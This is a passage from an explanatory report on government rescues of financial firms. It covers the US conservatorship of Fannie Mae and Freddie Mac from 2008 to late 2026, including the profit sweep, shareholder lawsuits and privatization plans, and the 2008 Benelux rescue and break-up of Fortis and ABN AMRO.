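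### Why the Treasury wanted conservatorship

Paulson had told Lockhart that he would commit public money to the companies only if they were in conservatorship. Buying new common shares instead would have also helped existing shareholders. Letting the companies default would have hurt banks, insurers and foreign central banks, which had treated their securities as nearly as safe as government debt. Foreign official institutions held almost $1 trillion of them. In his memoir, which Frame and colleagues cite, Paulson recalls learning that Russian officials had proposed to China that the two countries sell their holdings together to force a rescue.

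The government could have protected the same creditors through receivership by putting public money into the successor companies. But nobody knew how far house prices would fall. A receiver would have had to separate good assets from bad while losses were still growing, and the successors might have failed too.

Receivership would also have disrupted the companies' derivatives, the contracts they used to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. A receiver had one business day to decide whether each trading partner's contracts would go to the successor or stay with the failed company. Depending on the decision, the partner could end its contracts at once. The appointment of a conservator did not give trading partners that right.

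The remaining reasons were political. Receivership might have returned the two companies to private owners within five years, with the old charter and much the same conflict between profit and public purpose. The Treasury hoped that open-ended control would force Congress to choose a better system, since the alternative was government control of American housing finance. A later administration could also turn the conservatorship into a receivership. But the open end date also allowed Congress to postpone the choice. Receivership's five-year limit might have forced a decision sooner, though perhaps a bad one.

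Full nationalization would have given George W. Bush's administration more direct control, but according to Frame and colleagues, the administration opposed it on principle, along with anything that looked like open-ended government involvement. Buying more than 80% of the companies would also have required the Treasury to put their assets and debts on the government's balance sheet. Lockhart put their debt and guaranteed securities at $5.4 trillion, as much as the entire federal debt held by the public, so counting all of it would have roughly doubled the reported total.

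The Treasury took the right to buy 79.9% of each company. This kept their debts off the government's books but did little to reduce the risk to taxpayers, since the Treasury had promised to cover the companies' losses up to a very high limit.

### What the Treasury promised and received

The Treasury signed a contract with each company on 7 September and revised both later that month. FHFA signed for the companies as their conservator, so one part of the government agreed terms with another.

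The Treasury's main promise was to provide each company with up to $100 billion if needed. Under Fannie Mae's *Amended and Restated Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2008), FHFA compares the company's assets with its debts each quarter. If the debts are larger, FHFA can ask the Treasury for the difference, which the Treasury must normally pay within 60 days. FHFA can ask for faster payment if the company would otherwise have to enter receivership. The Treasury cannot cancel the commitment on the grounds that the company's finances have worsened. The payments cover the shortfall that would trigger compulsory receivership, but they only raise the company's net worth to zero and don't build any capital.

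The Treasury raised the limit on its funding for each company to $200 billion in February 2009. In December 2009, shortly before its emergency powers expired, it removed the limit through the end of 2012.

In return, the Treasury received senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of all other shares but behind the companies' debts. Each company issued $1 billion of this stock at the start as a fee for the commitment. Every dollar a company later drew added a dollar to the Treasury's claim. The stock paid a dividend of 10% a year on the whole claim.

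The warrants gave the Treasury the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock. If the companies recovered and the Treasury exercised the warrants, the old common shareholders would keep about a fifth of their former stake. The Treasury had not done so by 2015.

The contracts also required the companies to pay a regular commitment fee from 2010, to compensate the public for continuing to carry the risk. The Treasury could waive the fee for up to a year at a time if the mortgage market was weak. It did so every time and then suspended the fee in 2012, so the companies never paid it. Paulson had expected the fee to put pressure on Congress.

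The companies also needed the Treasury's consent to issue or buy back shares, pay dividends to other shareholders, merge with another firm, or borrow more than 110% of what they had owed in June 2008. Although the Act had made FHFA independent of every other agency, FHFA needed the Treasury's consent to end either conservatorship, except by moving the company into receivership. The contracts required each company to shrink its own portfolio by at least 10% a year from 2010 until it fell below $250 billion, but set no such limit on the guarantees, which caused most of the losses.

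### Drawing public money to pay the public

A company with no capital has to pay its dividend out of that year's earnings. If the earnings are too small, paying the Treasury's dividend pushes the company's assets below its debts, and the Treasury has to cover the shortfall.

Suppose the Treasury has a claim of $50 billion on a company whose assets exactly equal its debts. The company earns $3 billion a year before the dividend. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

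| Year | Treasury's claim at start | Dividend at 10% | Earnings | New draw | Treasury's claim at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 56.6 |

After three years the Treasury has received $15.6 billion in dividends and paid out $6.6 billion in draws. The $9 billion difference equals the company's earnings, so the Treasury would have had the same cash if it had taken those earnings each year. But its claim has grown by $6.6 billion, which raises next year's dividend, and its limited funding commitment has $6.6 billion less to cover real losses.

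The actual amounts were much larger. From 2008 to 2011 the two companies drew $187.5 billion and paid $36 billion in dividends. The dividends added to the shortfalls that the draws covered, so close to a fifth of the public money went back to the Treasury. By the end, the Treasury's claim was about $189.5 billion, including the initial $2 billion, and the dividend on it was about $19 billion a year. In a court brief, the Department of Justice (2020) acknowledged that for numerous quarters the companies had drawn money "just to pay dividends to Treasury".

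Most of the draws still covered real losses. The guarantees on home loans lost about $215 billion over the four years, almost all of which was money set aside for expected defaults. In 2012 house prices steadied, and the companies earned $16 billion after paying the dividend. That August the Treasury and FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with the profit sweep, which sent nearly all profits to the Treasury.

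### The assessment of 2015

Frame and colleagues judge the rescue against five aims of their own. They conclude that it largely succeeded in keeping mortgage lending going, protecting the companies' bondholders, and wiping out their shareholders. In their view, it did much worse at letting the government use the companies to help the wider economy and at leading to a better system of housing finance.

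The evidence for the first two aims is good. On the first trading day after the announcement, the extra interest that investors demanded over government bonds fell by about 0.3 percentage points on Fannie Mae's five-year debt and about 0.5 points on the companies' mortgage securities. Within a week, mortgage rates had fallen by about 0.4 percentage points. Investors had plainly been worried about default. But the announcement combined conservatorship with the Treasury's money, so the price changes can't show how much conservatorship itself contributed.

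The relief was also brief, as the companies' borrowing costs rose above their pre-takeover level after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September. They fell again once the Federal Reserve announced in November that it would buy up to $600 billion of the companies' debt and securities. Frame and colleagues think the Federal Reserve would probably not have bought them without the rescue. All four worked for the Federal Reserve, which had endorsed the takeover, though they are frank about the takeover's failures.

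Lending continued after 2008, and the two companies guaranteed around 60% of new mortgages, almost twice their share at the height of the boom, while private securitization fell to nearly nothing. The new loans they guaranteed were also safer. The average borrower's credit score rose from below 720 in 2006 and 2007 to around 760 from 2009, partly because the companies had begun charging riskier borrowers more.

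Common shares fell below $1, from $60 a year earlier, and the older preferred shares also lost most of their value. Several small banks that held the preferred shares got into trouble. But the companies kept paying their subordinated bonds, which rank below their other debts. One argument is that those bondholders should have taken a loss, as a warning to people who lend to similar companies.

On the fourth aim, FHFA's duty to protect the companies' finances conflicted with the government's wish to revive the housing market. The companies demanded that banks buy back defaulted loans if they found flaws in the paperwork, even flaws that had not caused the default. This recovered money, but lenders said that fear of these demands made them stricter with new borrowers. At the end of 2009 almost a quarter of mortgage borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. In 2010 the Treasury began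 a scheme to forgive part of such debts, but FHFA refused to let the companies join because it feared that borrowers would stop paying to qualify. Timothy Geithner, who followed Paulson as Treasury Secretary, wrote that it was "amazing how little actual authority we had" over companies that depended on Treasury cash. The Treasury could block the companies' major decisions, but it could not order FHFA to spend the companies' money on the Treasury's housing policy.

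Frame and colleagues consider the failure to meet the fifth aim the most important. In 2011 the Obama administration published a paper that called for winding the companies down, but it offered three replacements without choosing one. Many people in Washington agreed that a mostly private system should take over, but they disagreed about how to protect taxpayers while keeping the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage and affordable loans. A reform bill passed a Senate committee in 2014 but went no further that year.

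The rescue kept mortgages available, which made reform less urgent. Uncertainty about the government's plans also discouraged private investors from returning, which made Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac harder to replace. The two companies owned or guaranteed 47% of home mortgage debt in 2013, up from 40% before the takeover. Some observers feared that Congress would eventually find deeper reform too difficult, and that the companies would return to private owners with little change to their charters.

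## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under state control since 2012

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began their nineteenth year in conservatorship in September 2026. They have paid the US Treasury about $110 billion more than they drew from it, yet the Treasury's claim on them has almost doubled since 2012. Most of the payments came from the profit sweep, which sent the companies' profits to the Treasury. Later amendments let the companies keep their earnings but increased the Treasury's claim by the same amounts.

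### The profit sweep of August 2012

On 17 August 2012 the Treasury and FHFA changed the dividend terms on the Treasury's senior preferred stock. The companies together had owed about $19 billion a year, whether or not they had earned it. From January 2013 each company instead had to pay its entire net worth above a small reserve every quarter, and owed no dividend if it made no profit. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Notes to the Financial Statements*, the reserve started at $3 billion and was to decline to zero.

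The government's main argument was that draws to pay the old dividend would reduce the rescue money once the Treasury's promise of unlimited funding expired at the end of 2012. FHFA's October 2012 projections showed smaller and steadier draws, partly because of the new rule and partly because expected credit losses had fallen (National Mortgage Professional, *GSEs Have Drawn $187.5 Billion From Treasury Department*, 2012).

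Another reason the Treasury gave was that it intended to wind the companies down and not let them rebuild their capital and return to the market in their old form. In 2008, however, FHFA had presented conservatorship as a way back to normal business.

Investors who still held the old shares objected that FHFA had signed away the companies' profits just as they were recovering. They also pointed to a simpler way to end the circular draws. The contracts already let a company that was short of cash add the dividend to the Treasury's claim, at a rate of 12% instead of 10%. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies had asked the Treasury for cash instead. Adding the dividend to the claim would have made it grow faster but left the funding commitment intact for real losses.

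### What the Treasury collected

The companies' last quarterly payment under the old rule was $4.7 billion, a rate of $18.9 billion a year. FHFA's *Dividends on Enterprise Draws from Treasury* (2023) shows that in 2013 Fannie Mae paid $82.5 billion and Freddie Mac $47.6 billion. The total of $130 billion was almost seven times the old annual rate.

Much of the increase came from an accounting change. Both companies had written down their deferred tax assets when they expected to keep losing money. In 2013 they expected profits again and restored these assets to their books. This raised their net worth by tens of billions of dollars without bringing in any cash, but the sweep still required them to pay the Treasury in cash. In June 2013, Fannie Mae made a quarterly payment of $59.4 billion.

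The table below shows what would have happened if the Treasury had kept charging 10% and counted any payments above that as repayment. It starts from the Treasury's claim of $189.5 billion at the end of 2012 and uses the companies' actual payments. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Paid | 10% dividend on remaining claim | Left for repayment | Claim at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
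| 2013 | 130.0 | 18.9 | 111.1 | 78.4 |
| 2014 | 40.2 | 7.8 | 32.4 | 46.0 |
| 2015 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| 2016 | 14.6 | 3.5 | 11.1 | 23.7 |
| 2017 | 23.0 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| 2018 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 13.2 | 0 |

On these terms the companies would have paid off the claim in 2018, even after drawing about $4 billion more early that year. This is a good argument for the shareholders, but the companies would have been left with almost no capital, because every dollar went to the Treasury. The Treasury was also still promising to cover their losses, and it never collected the fee the contracts allowed for that promise.

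None of the companies' payments reduced the Treasury's claim, because they were dividends, the price of using the Treasury's money. The contracts barred the companies from paying down most of the claim while the funding commitment remained open. The Congressional Research Service points out that the sweep also prevented them from saving up to redeem the Treasury's shares.

The companies have drawn about $191 billion since 2008 and paid $301 billion. From 2013 until their last dividend in mid-2019, they paid about $246 billion, which was $123 billion more than the old dividend would have cost. Most of that difference arose in 2013, when they paid an extra $111 billion. In 2015, 2016 and 2018 they paid less than the $18.9 billion a year due under the old rule, so the new rule did help them in weaker years, as the government had said it would. Under the old rule, however, they could have kept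 the extra $111 billion from 2013 for those years.

### The shareholders in court

Shareholders began suing in June 2013. They argued that the sweep violated the 2008 Act, the Constitution and their contracts with the companies. So far only the contract claim has won them money.

In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument based on the Act. The judges held that agreeing to the sweep was within FHFA's powers as conservator, which the Act forbids courts to restrain. They read "may" in the Act as permitting but not requiring FHFA to preserve the companies' assets. But they allowed some of the contract claims to continue.

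The Supreme Court also upheld FHFA's power to agree to the sweep in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). It relied on a clause that lets FHFA act in the best interests of the company or of the agency itself. FHFA could therefore choose a course that was worse for the company but better for the public. The justices thought FHFA could reasonably have seen the sweep as a way to protect the Treasury's funding commitment, on which the mortgage market depended.

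The shareholders did win a constitutional point in *Collins*. The Court struck down the Act's rule that the president could dismiss FHFA's director only for cause. The ruling did not cancel the sweep, and shareholders could claim compensation only if they showed that the restriction had harmed them. Fannie Mae's quarterly report for June, *Form 10-Q* (2026), describes one case on this question, *Rop v. FHFA*. A Michigan court dismissed the case in March 2026, and the shareholders have appealed.

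The ruling had a larger effect on who controlled the companies. The lawsuit was meant to limit the government's power over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the ruling gave the White House more of it. President Joe Biden replaced FHFA's director, Mark Calabria, on the day of the decision, and every later president could do the same.

The contract claims went to trial in *Fairholme Funds v. FHFA*. The first jury deadlocked in 2022, but in August 2023 a second jury found that FHFA had breached the implied duty of good faith in the shareholders' contracts. It awarded about $612 million, based on the fall in share prices when investors learned of the sweep. Fannie Mae's preferred shareholders are to receive $299.4 million of this, plus $199.7 million in interest. The appeals court affirmed the judgment on 24 July 2026, though Fannie Mae reported that further action was under consideration. The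 award equals about 0.5% of the extra $123 billion that the Treasury collected, and it does not change the Treasury's claim.

### Failed bills and the plan of 2019

Congress considered several replacements for the companies. In July 2013 a House committee approved the PATH Act, which would have phased both out over about five years and left most mortgages without a federal guarantee. The full House never voted on it. In 2014 Senators Tim Johnson and Mike Crapo proposed a federal insurer that would pay only after private investors had absorbed the first 10% of losses. Their bill passed the Banking Committee 13 to 9 but never reached the Senate floor. Several Democrats thought it did too little for poorer borrowers, and some Republicans opposed any permanent guarantee.

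In December 2015 Congress barred the Treasury from selling its senior preferred stock for two years without new legislation, which it then did not pass. The ban stopped the administration from choosing a replacement while lawmakers could not agree on one themselves.

In September 2019, the first Trump administration asked Congress for an explicit guarantee that the companies would pay for, but it was also prepared to act alone. Its plan listed steps that the Treasury and FHFA could take without Congress: letting the companies keep their earnings, setting a higher capital requirement, and ending the conservatorships once the companies were strong enough. Calabria finished the capital rule in late 2020. But the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, never settled what would happen to the Treasury's own claim, and the administration left office with both companies still in conservatorship.

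### Keeping profits without getting closer to repayment

The Treasury and FHFA relaxed the sweep in stages, through the letter agreements of 2017 and 2019, described in FHFA's *Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements*, and a further agreement in January 2021.

| Date | What each company could keep | Treasury's claim |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | $3 billion, declining to zero | unchanged |
| December 2017 | $3 billion | rose by $3 billion for each company |
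| September 2019 | $25 billion for Fannie Mae, $20 billion for Freddie Mac | rose as the companies kept more |
| January 2021 | all earnings until it met the new capital rule | rises as the companies keep more |

Suppose a company has a net worth of 20 and the Treasury has a claim of 200. The company would need another 180 before anything was left for the old shareholders. If it earns 15 and keeps it, its net worth rises to 35, but the Treasury's claim rises to 215, so the shareholders are still 180 short. The company's creditors are safer, because it can absorb a larger loss before needing public money.

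Fannie Mae (2026) reported that its net worth grew by $95.5 billion between the start of 2020 and the end of 2025. This growth gave the company a cushion it had lacked since 2008. But because the Treasury's claim grew along with the company's net worth, no amount of profit retained on these terms would pay off the Treasury.

The 2021 agreement also let FHFA release a company without the Treasury's consent once the main lawsuits were over and the company's core capital had reached 3% of its assets. It also limited some riskier lending, but the Biden administration suspended those limits in September 2021. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Treasury and FHFA restored the Treasury's right to refuse a release and agreed to seek public comment on the likely effects before any release.

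### The share sale discussed from August 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and that August he met the heads of several large banks to discuss selling shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bloomberg (2026) describes a plan to sell 5% to 15% of the stock for about $30 billion, which could value the two companies at $500 billion or more.

Such a sale would not end state control. The Treasury could remain the dominant owner, and FHFA could stay on as conservator. New investors would own part of companies whose directors owe their duties only to FHFA.

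The sale did not go ahead in 2025. In early 2026 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said Trump would decide within a month or two. In June Trump gave Pulte a second job as acting director of national intelligence. Asked whether the sale was off, Trump said it was not, but that there was no rush. Susan Wachter, a professor of real estate and finance at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the effort had stalled (Delouya, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*).

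### Required capital

Fannie Mae reported a net worth of $105.5 billion in autumn 2025 but had regulatory capital of minus $25 billion, a gap explained by National Mortgage News. Most of the net worth belongs to the Treasury. Regulators do not count the Treasury's senior preferred stock as capital, because a company meant to stand on its own should not rely on government money to absorb its losses, and they also exclude deferred tax assets.

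The company said it would have to fill that shortfall and then raise another $190 billion to meet its full requirement. It made a profit of $14.4 billion in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA gives annual update on FHLBs, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2026). At that rate, doing both would take about 15 years.

FHFA could shorten the wait by lowering the requirement. The full $190 billion is roughly $4.60 for every $100 of mortgages that Fannie Mae finances or guarantees. Before 2008 the law required only 45 cents for every $100 of guarantees. A lower requirement would make the company easier to sell, but it would bring back some of the weakness that led to the takeover.

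### The Treasury's claim

By the end of 2025 the companies owed the Treasury about $355 billion, according to Commercial Observer's *Multifamily Financing Market in Limbo Amid Fannie, Freddie Privatization Unknowns*. Investors would pay little for new common shares that ranked behind a claim of this size.

Once Fannie Mae has met its capital requirement, it must again pay the Treasury a quarterly dividend equal to the growth in its net worth or to 10% a year of the Treasury's claim, whichever is less. Freddie Mac has similar terms. Ten per cent of the Treasury's combined claim of $355 billion is $35.5 billion a year, while the two companies together earned $25.1 billion in 2025. At that level of earnings, the Treasury would again take all of their profits.

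To attract private investors, the Treasury would have to cancel its claim, reduce it or exchange it for common shares. An exchange would also help the companies meet their capital requirement, because common shares count toward it, but it would leave existing shareholders with a much smaller stake.

### Who would gain from a sale

The choice between these options could shift tens of billions of dollars between the public and the old common shareholders. If the companies are worth $500 billion, leaving aside the older preferred shares, $145 billion remains after the Treasury collects its $355 billion. The Treasury can then use its warrants to take 79.9% of the common stock, which leaves about $29 billion for the old common shareholders. If the Treasury instead cancels its claim and uses only the warrants, they keep about $100 billion, and the extra $71 billion comes from the public.

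Some of those shareholders are prominent supporters of the president. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman holds stakes that analysts valued at about $1 billion in early 2025, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky*, a public radio report from early 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren said she feared that the administration was thinking more about billionaires than about young families buying their first home. Ackman denied that investors were looking for a gift. The administration would decide how much the old shares were worth, so any generous settlement would look like a favour, while a harsh one would probably bring more lawsuits.

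### Mortgage rates without a guarantee

Wachter and many other experts warn that without an explicit promise of government support, investors in the companies' securities would demand higher interest rates, and lenders would pass the cost on to borrowers. An increase of a quarter of a percentage point on a 30-year, $400,000 loan at 7.5% would raise the monthly payment by about $69.

The government could keep a guarantee in place and charge the companies for it, though Wachter thinks the fee could raise mortgage rates. A properly priced guarantee would protect taxpayers better than the free, unofficial one that existed before 2008, but voters with mortgages would see the cost.

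### New uses for the conservator's control

In March 2025 Pulte dismissed many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards. Federal law bars FHFA's director from holding any position at either company. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist whom Pulte had removed from one of the boards, considers the appointment legally dubious, while FHFA says Pulte has the authority. The appointment may have changed little in law, since a conservator already has the board's powers, but one official now regulates the companies, controls them as conservator and chairs their boards.

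In January 2026 Trump ordered the purchase of $200 billion in mortgage bonds to make housing more affordable. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to roughly match the pace at which the Federal Reserve was reducing its own holdings, about $15 billion a month. At that pace, the purchases would take just over a year. Reuters' *Bessent* reports that he did not expect them to lower mortgage rates directly, but thought they might do so by narrowing the gap between yields on the companies' bonds and on government debt. Pulte announced the first $3 billion of purchases a day after the order.

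In 2010 FHFA was free to refuse the Treasury's debt forgiveness scheme, but by 2026 the president could dismiss its director at will, and the director did what the president asked. The order also reversed the original rescue's requirement that the companies shrink their own holdings of mortgages and securities.

Fannie Mae's investments became riskier in the first half of 2026. A half-point rise in interest rates would have reduced the value of its net portfolio by about $220 million at the end of 2025 and by $1.5 billion in June 2026. Fannie Mae attributes the increase to a new strategy of holding longer-term investments, including US government bonds, which makes its earnings less sensitive to short-term rates. The possible loss is still small compared with the company's net worth of $116.5 billion at the time.

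Congress has also used the companies to raise money. A 2011 law made them charge an extra 0.1 percentage points on the home loans they guarantee and send the money to the Treasury, to help pay for a temporary payroll tax cut. Congress later extended the charge in an infrastructure law. On a $400,000 mortgage, the charge starts at about $400 a year. Fannie Mae recorded $1.7 billion of income from it in the first half of 2026, on top of the profits that the Treasury has claimed.

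### Release or continued control

Supporters of ending the conservatorships say that the companies can now operate without state support and that selling shares would raise money for a government deep in debt. Fannie Mae has made a profit every year since 2012. Many conservatives also object in principle to the state's large role in housing finance.

Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, thinks raising money is a poor reason to sell the companies. The government already controls them and has a right to their profits, so a sale would exchange an asset for its value in cash. That is true if the price is fair. But a sale would also make private shareholders take the first losses in a future housing crash, which would reduce the risk to taxpayers if the companies held enough capital. Currently, the public has a claim on nearly all the profits and bears most of the risk.

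The main argument for keeping state control is that the companies have supplied mortgage credit throughout the conservatorship, and a badly planned exit could raise rates for millions of borrowers. Dwight Dunton, who runs a company that invests in apartment buildings, told Commercial Observer that conservatorship had been good for his part of the market because it brought more attention to affordable housing. He worried most about rules that changed suddenly or repeatedly. Toby Cobb, a property lender, suggested selling the apartment-loan business first. It makes up about 10% of the companies' loans, and he thinks its borrowers need government support less than households do.

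Ackman has raised a different concern, about what a later government might do with the companies. *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman* (McAlinden, 2026) reports that he wants the conservatorships to end by the end of 2027. He stands to make a great deal of money from an exit, but the concern is reasonable, and it applies to the current administration too. A president who can order $200 billion of bond purchases could order the companies to do other things, and the courts have left FHFA with very wide powers. Control becomes more useful to whoever holds office the longer it lasts, which gives each administration a reason to keep it.

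### The position in late 2026

Between July and September 2026, Fannie Mae made a profit of $4.2 billion, more than in any of the previous four quarters. Its net worth reached $119.6 billion, but its core capital was still negative $30 billion (Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year while setting aside more*). The company's economists expected mortgage rates to average 7.5% through 2027, which makes any plan that might raise rates harder to defend.

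On 20 October Bessent said he imagined the administration would tackle the ownership structure in "the next year, the year after". Mueller (2026), in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, took this to mean that the government would not loosen its control soon. By mid-November Pascus (2026), in *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart*, was calling the privatization effort a failure.

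The companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans when the state took over, and their combined loan portfolios had grown to an estimated $7.5 trillion by the start of 2026. The Treasury's warrants expire on 7 September 2028, twenty years after it signed the first contracts. If it has not used or extended them by then, it will lose its right to 79.9% of the common stock but will keep its much larger claim through the senior preferred shares.

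## Fortis and ABN AMRO: one bank divided between states

Fortis, a banking and insurance group based in Belgium and the Netherlands, ran out of cash three weeks after the United States took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 28 September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to rescue it together. Within a week the Dutch state had bought the Dutch businesses, and Belgium had bought the rest of the bank to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Belgium gave up control within eight months, while the Netherlands kept a majority of its bank for about fifteen years. In October 2026 both states still owned bank shares from the rescue.

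### The purchase of ABN AMRO

In October 2007 Fortis, the Royal Bank of Scotland and the Spanish bank Santander bought ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank they planned to split among themselves. Fortis agreed to pay €24 billion for its part, mainly the Dutch branches and the private bank for wealthy customers.

The European Commission's *Restructuring aid to Fortis Bank and Fortis Bank Luxembourg* (2008) lists the ABN AMRO purchase first among the causes of the group's failure. Fortis had planned to raise part of the price by selling securities and packaged loans, but the American mortgage crisis drove investors away. A delay in selling part of its fund manager to the Chinese group Ping An left it another €2.1 billion short. Fortis also held structured credits (securities built from other loans) with a face value of €41.7 billion, and had to write them down repeatedly. When it tried to strengthen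 its capital in June 2008, shareholders objected and investors became more suspicious.

On Friday 26 September the board concluded that Fortis, which had a balance sheet of €974 billion, would be €30 billion short of cash by Monday. Northern Rock had also run short of cash, but it was a smaller bank. Belgium later told the Commission that Fortis had a solvency problem too, because of losses on its structured credits and on what it had bought from ABN AMRO.

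### Three minority stakes

Over the weekend Fortis looked for a buyer. BNP Paribas offered €2 a share but wanted guarantees from the Belgian government, and the Dutch bank ING offered €1.50. Fortis shares had closed at €5.20 on Friday, so the Belgian government considered both offers too low.

On Sunday evening the three governments announced that they would invest €11.2 billion and each take just under half of the bank in its own country. Belgium put €4.7 billion into Fortis Bank, the main bank in Brussels. Luxembourg lent money to the local subsidiary and immediately asked to convert the loan into shares. The Dutch state was to pay €4 billion for 49% of Fortis Bank Nederland (FBN). The group's chairman, Maurice Lippens, resigned, and Fortis agreed to sell its part of ABN AMRO, according to East & Partners' *Fortis saved by Benelux nations* (2008).

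The plan did not give the three states joint control of the group. Fortis Bank in Brussels owned the Dutch and Luxembourg banks, so the Dutch state would have been a minority shareholder in FBN, alongside a parent company almost half owned by Belgium. FBN also owed that parent roughly €50 billion. If the parent had run out of cash, a Dutch stake in FBN would have done little to protect Dutch savers.

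The announcement did not calm customers. Between Monday and Friday they withdrew €35.9 billion, more than three times what the governments had promised. The governments had offered capital, but Fortis needed cash within days. Other banks would lend to it only overnight, and it depended on emergency loans from Belgium's central bank.

### The separate deals of October 2008

Dutch supervisors suspected that Fortis Bank could no longer fund FBN and threatened to put FBN under trusteeship. Meanwhile, the Dutch government negotiated to buy the Dutch businesses outright and announced the purchase on Friday 3 October. It never carried out its part of the joint plan. Belgium went back to the bidders of the previous weekend, but only BNP Paribas was still interested.

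| Announced | Buyer | Purchase | Price in € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Belgium | 49.93% of Fortis Bank | 4.7 |
| 28 September | Luxembourg | loan convertible into 49.9% of the Luxembourg bank | 2.5, later 2.4 |
| 28 September | Netherlands | 49% of FBN | 4.0, never paid |
| 3 October | Netherlands | all of FBN, including Fortis's part of ABN AMRO | 12.8 |
| 3 October | Netherlands | the Dutch insurance business | 4.0 |
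| 5 October | Belgium | the rest of Fortis Bank | 4.7 |
| 5 October | BNP Paribas | 75% of Fortis Bank, from Belgium | 8.25, in its own shares |
| 5 October | BNP Paribas | 16% of the Luxembourg bank, from Luxembourg | 0.8 |
| 5 October | BNP Paribas | the Belgian insurance business, from Fortis | 5.5, later renegotiated |

When BNP Paribas took over the bank, a separate company was to hold €10.4 billion of the bank's riskiest structured credits. Fortis's holding company would own 66% of this company, Belgium 24% and BNP Paribas 10%. Belgium therefore kept part of the risk, much as Britain later kept Northern Rock's old mortgages when it sold the working bank to Virgin.

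The split followed the limits of each government's power. Dutch supervisors could seize a bank in the Netherlands but had no authority over its parent in Brussels. Belgium controlled the parent's funding but could not stop the Dutch from seizing FBN, which owed the parent a large sum. Each government had a duty to its own savers and taxpayers, and each had reason to fear that the other would act first. The businesses the Dutch bought had earned 40% to 50% of Fortis Bank's profit in the first half of 2008, so losing them made the Belgian bank harder to save alone. Even without them, its balance sheet was about €750 billion, roughly twice Belgium's annual economic output.

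The joint plan might have failed even if only one country had been involved, because it included no general guarantee of the bank's debts and depositors were already leaving. The split also helped Belgium in some ways. The Dutch state promised FBN up to €34 billion to repay its short-term debts to Fortis Bank and took over about €16 billion of long-term loans, which brought badly needed cash to Brussels. But the three governments had five days to strengthen their joint plan, and by the end the Netherlands had chosen to pay four times its original contribution for businesses it could control alone.

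### The shareholders' vote

Fortis's directors had sold most of the group in a few days without asking its shareholders, some of whom went to court in Brussels. On 12 December 2008, the Brussels appeal court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ordered a shareholder vote. A week later, Belgian Prime Minister Yves Leterme's government offered to resign over allegations that officials had tried to influence the judges.

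In February 2009 the shareholders narrowly rejected the sale to BNP Paribas. They also voted against the sale of the Dutch businesses, but the Dutch state already owned those and kept them. Belgium, BNP Paribas and Fortis then negotiated new terms, under which the holding company kept three quarters of the Belgian insurer, and Belgium and Luxembourg provided more public support. The European competition commissioner, Neelie Kroes, said this extra aid was necessary for the sale to go ahead, according to the news site Expatica. Shareholders approved the new terms in late April, and BNP Paribas took control in May.

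The delay was risky because lenders did not trust a bank whose ownership was uncertain. Even before the court's order, they had doubted that the sale was final, so BNP Paribas had to lend Fortis Bank very large amounts and Belgium had to guarantee some of the bank's borrowing.

Britain had passed a law to take Northern Rock's shares, and American law protected the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac who consented to conservatorship. Belgium instead relied on contracts with Fortis's board, so shareholders could challenge the board's right to sign them. Arranging contracts over a weekend was quicker than passing a new law, but it left the sale in doubt for seven months.

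Haste also affected prices. Belgium judged the first offers against a share price that was about to collapse, and a week later it had only one possible buyer. The Dutch state had an outside valuation when it bought FBN, but it did not send the European Commission a detailed examination of the businesses until March 2009. FBN reported a loss of €18.5 billion for 2008, and its equity fell from €21.8 billion to €2.9 billion.

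Investors also sued over what Fortis had told them about its finances in 2007 and 2008. In 2016 the holding company, by then an insurer called Ageas, agreed to pay them €1.2 billion. It later raised the offer to €1.3 billion, and an Amsterdam appeal court made the settlement binding in 2018, almost ten years after the rescue. Ageas's shareholders bore much of the cost, including some who had held Fortis shares in 2008.

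### Fortis's merger under Dutch ownership

The Dutch government decided in November 2008 to merge FBN with its part of ABN AMRO, as Fortis had intended. It first had to separate its part from a parent company it shared with the Royal Bank of Scotland and Santander. The work took until July 2010, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2011).

The state also inherited Fortis's commitment to sell some business-banking units. The Commission had required the sale in 2007 as a condition of letting Fortis buy its part of ABN AMRO, because the merged bank would otherwise have been too dominant. Fortis failed before completing the sale. The state sold the units to Deutsche Bank in April 2010 and put in €833 million of capital to cover the expected loss.

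This was one part of a second rescue, in which the Dutch government planned €6.89 billion of further support for the two banks during 2009. About €1.7 billion of it was insurance against losses on €34.5 billion of mortgages. The merged bank gave up this insurance in October 2010. Much of the rest covered the costs of separation and merger, which were both unfinished when the state took ownership.

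The merged bank kept the name ABN AMRO. Bloomberg's *Dutch to Cut ABN Amro Stake to 20%* describes how it later left some riskier businesses and concentrated on the Netherlands and north-western Europe. The state listed the bank on the Amsterdam stock exchange in November 2015, seven years after the rescue. The insurer that the state had bought alongside the bank, renamed ASR, was simpler to sell. The state listed it on the same exchange in 2016 and sold its last shares in the insurer in 2017.

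### NLFI and the terms of sale

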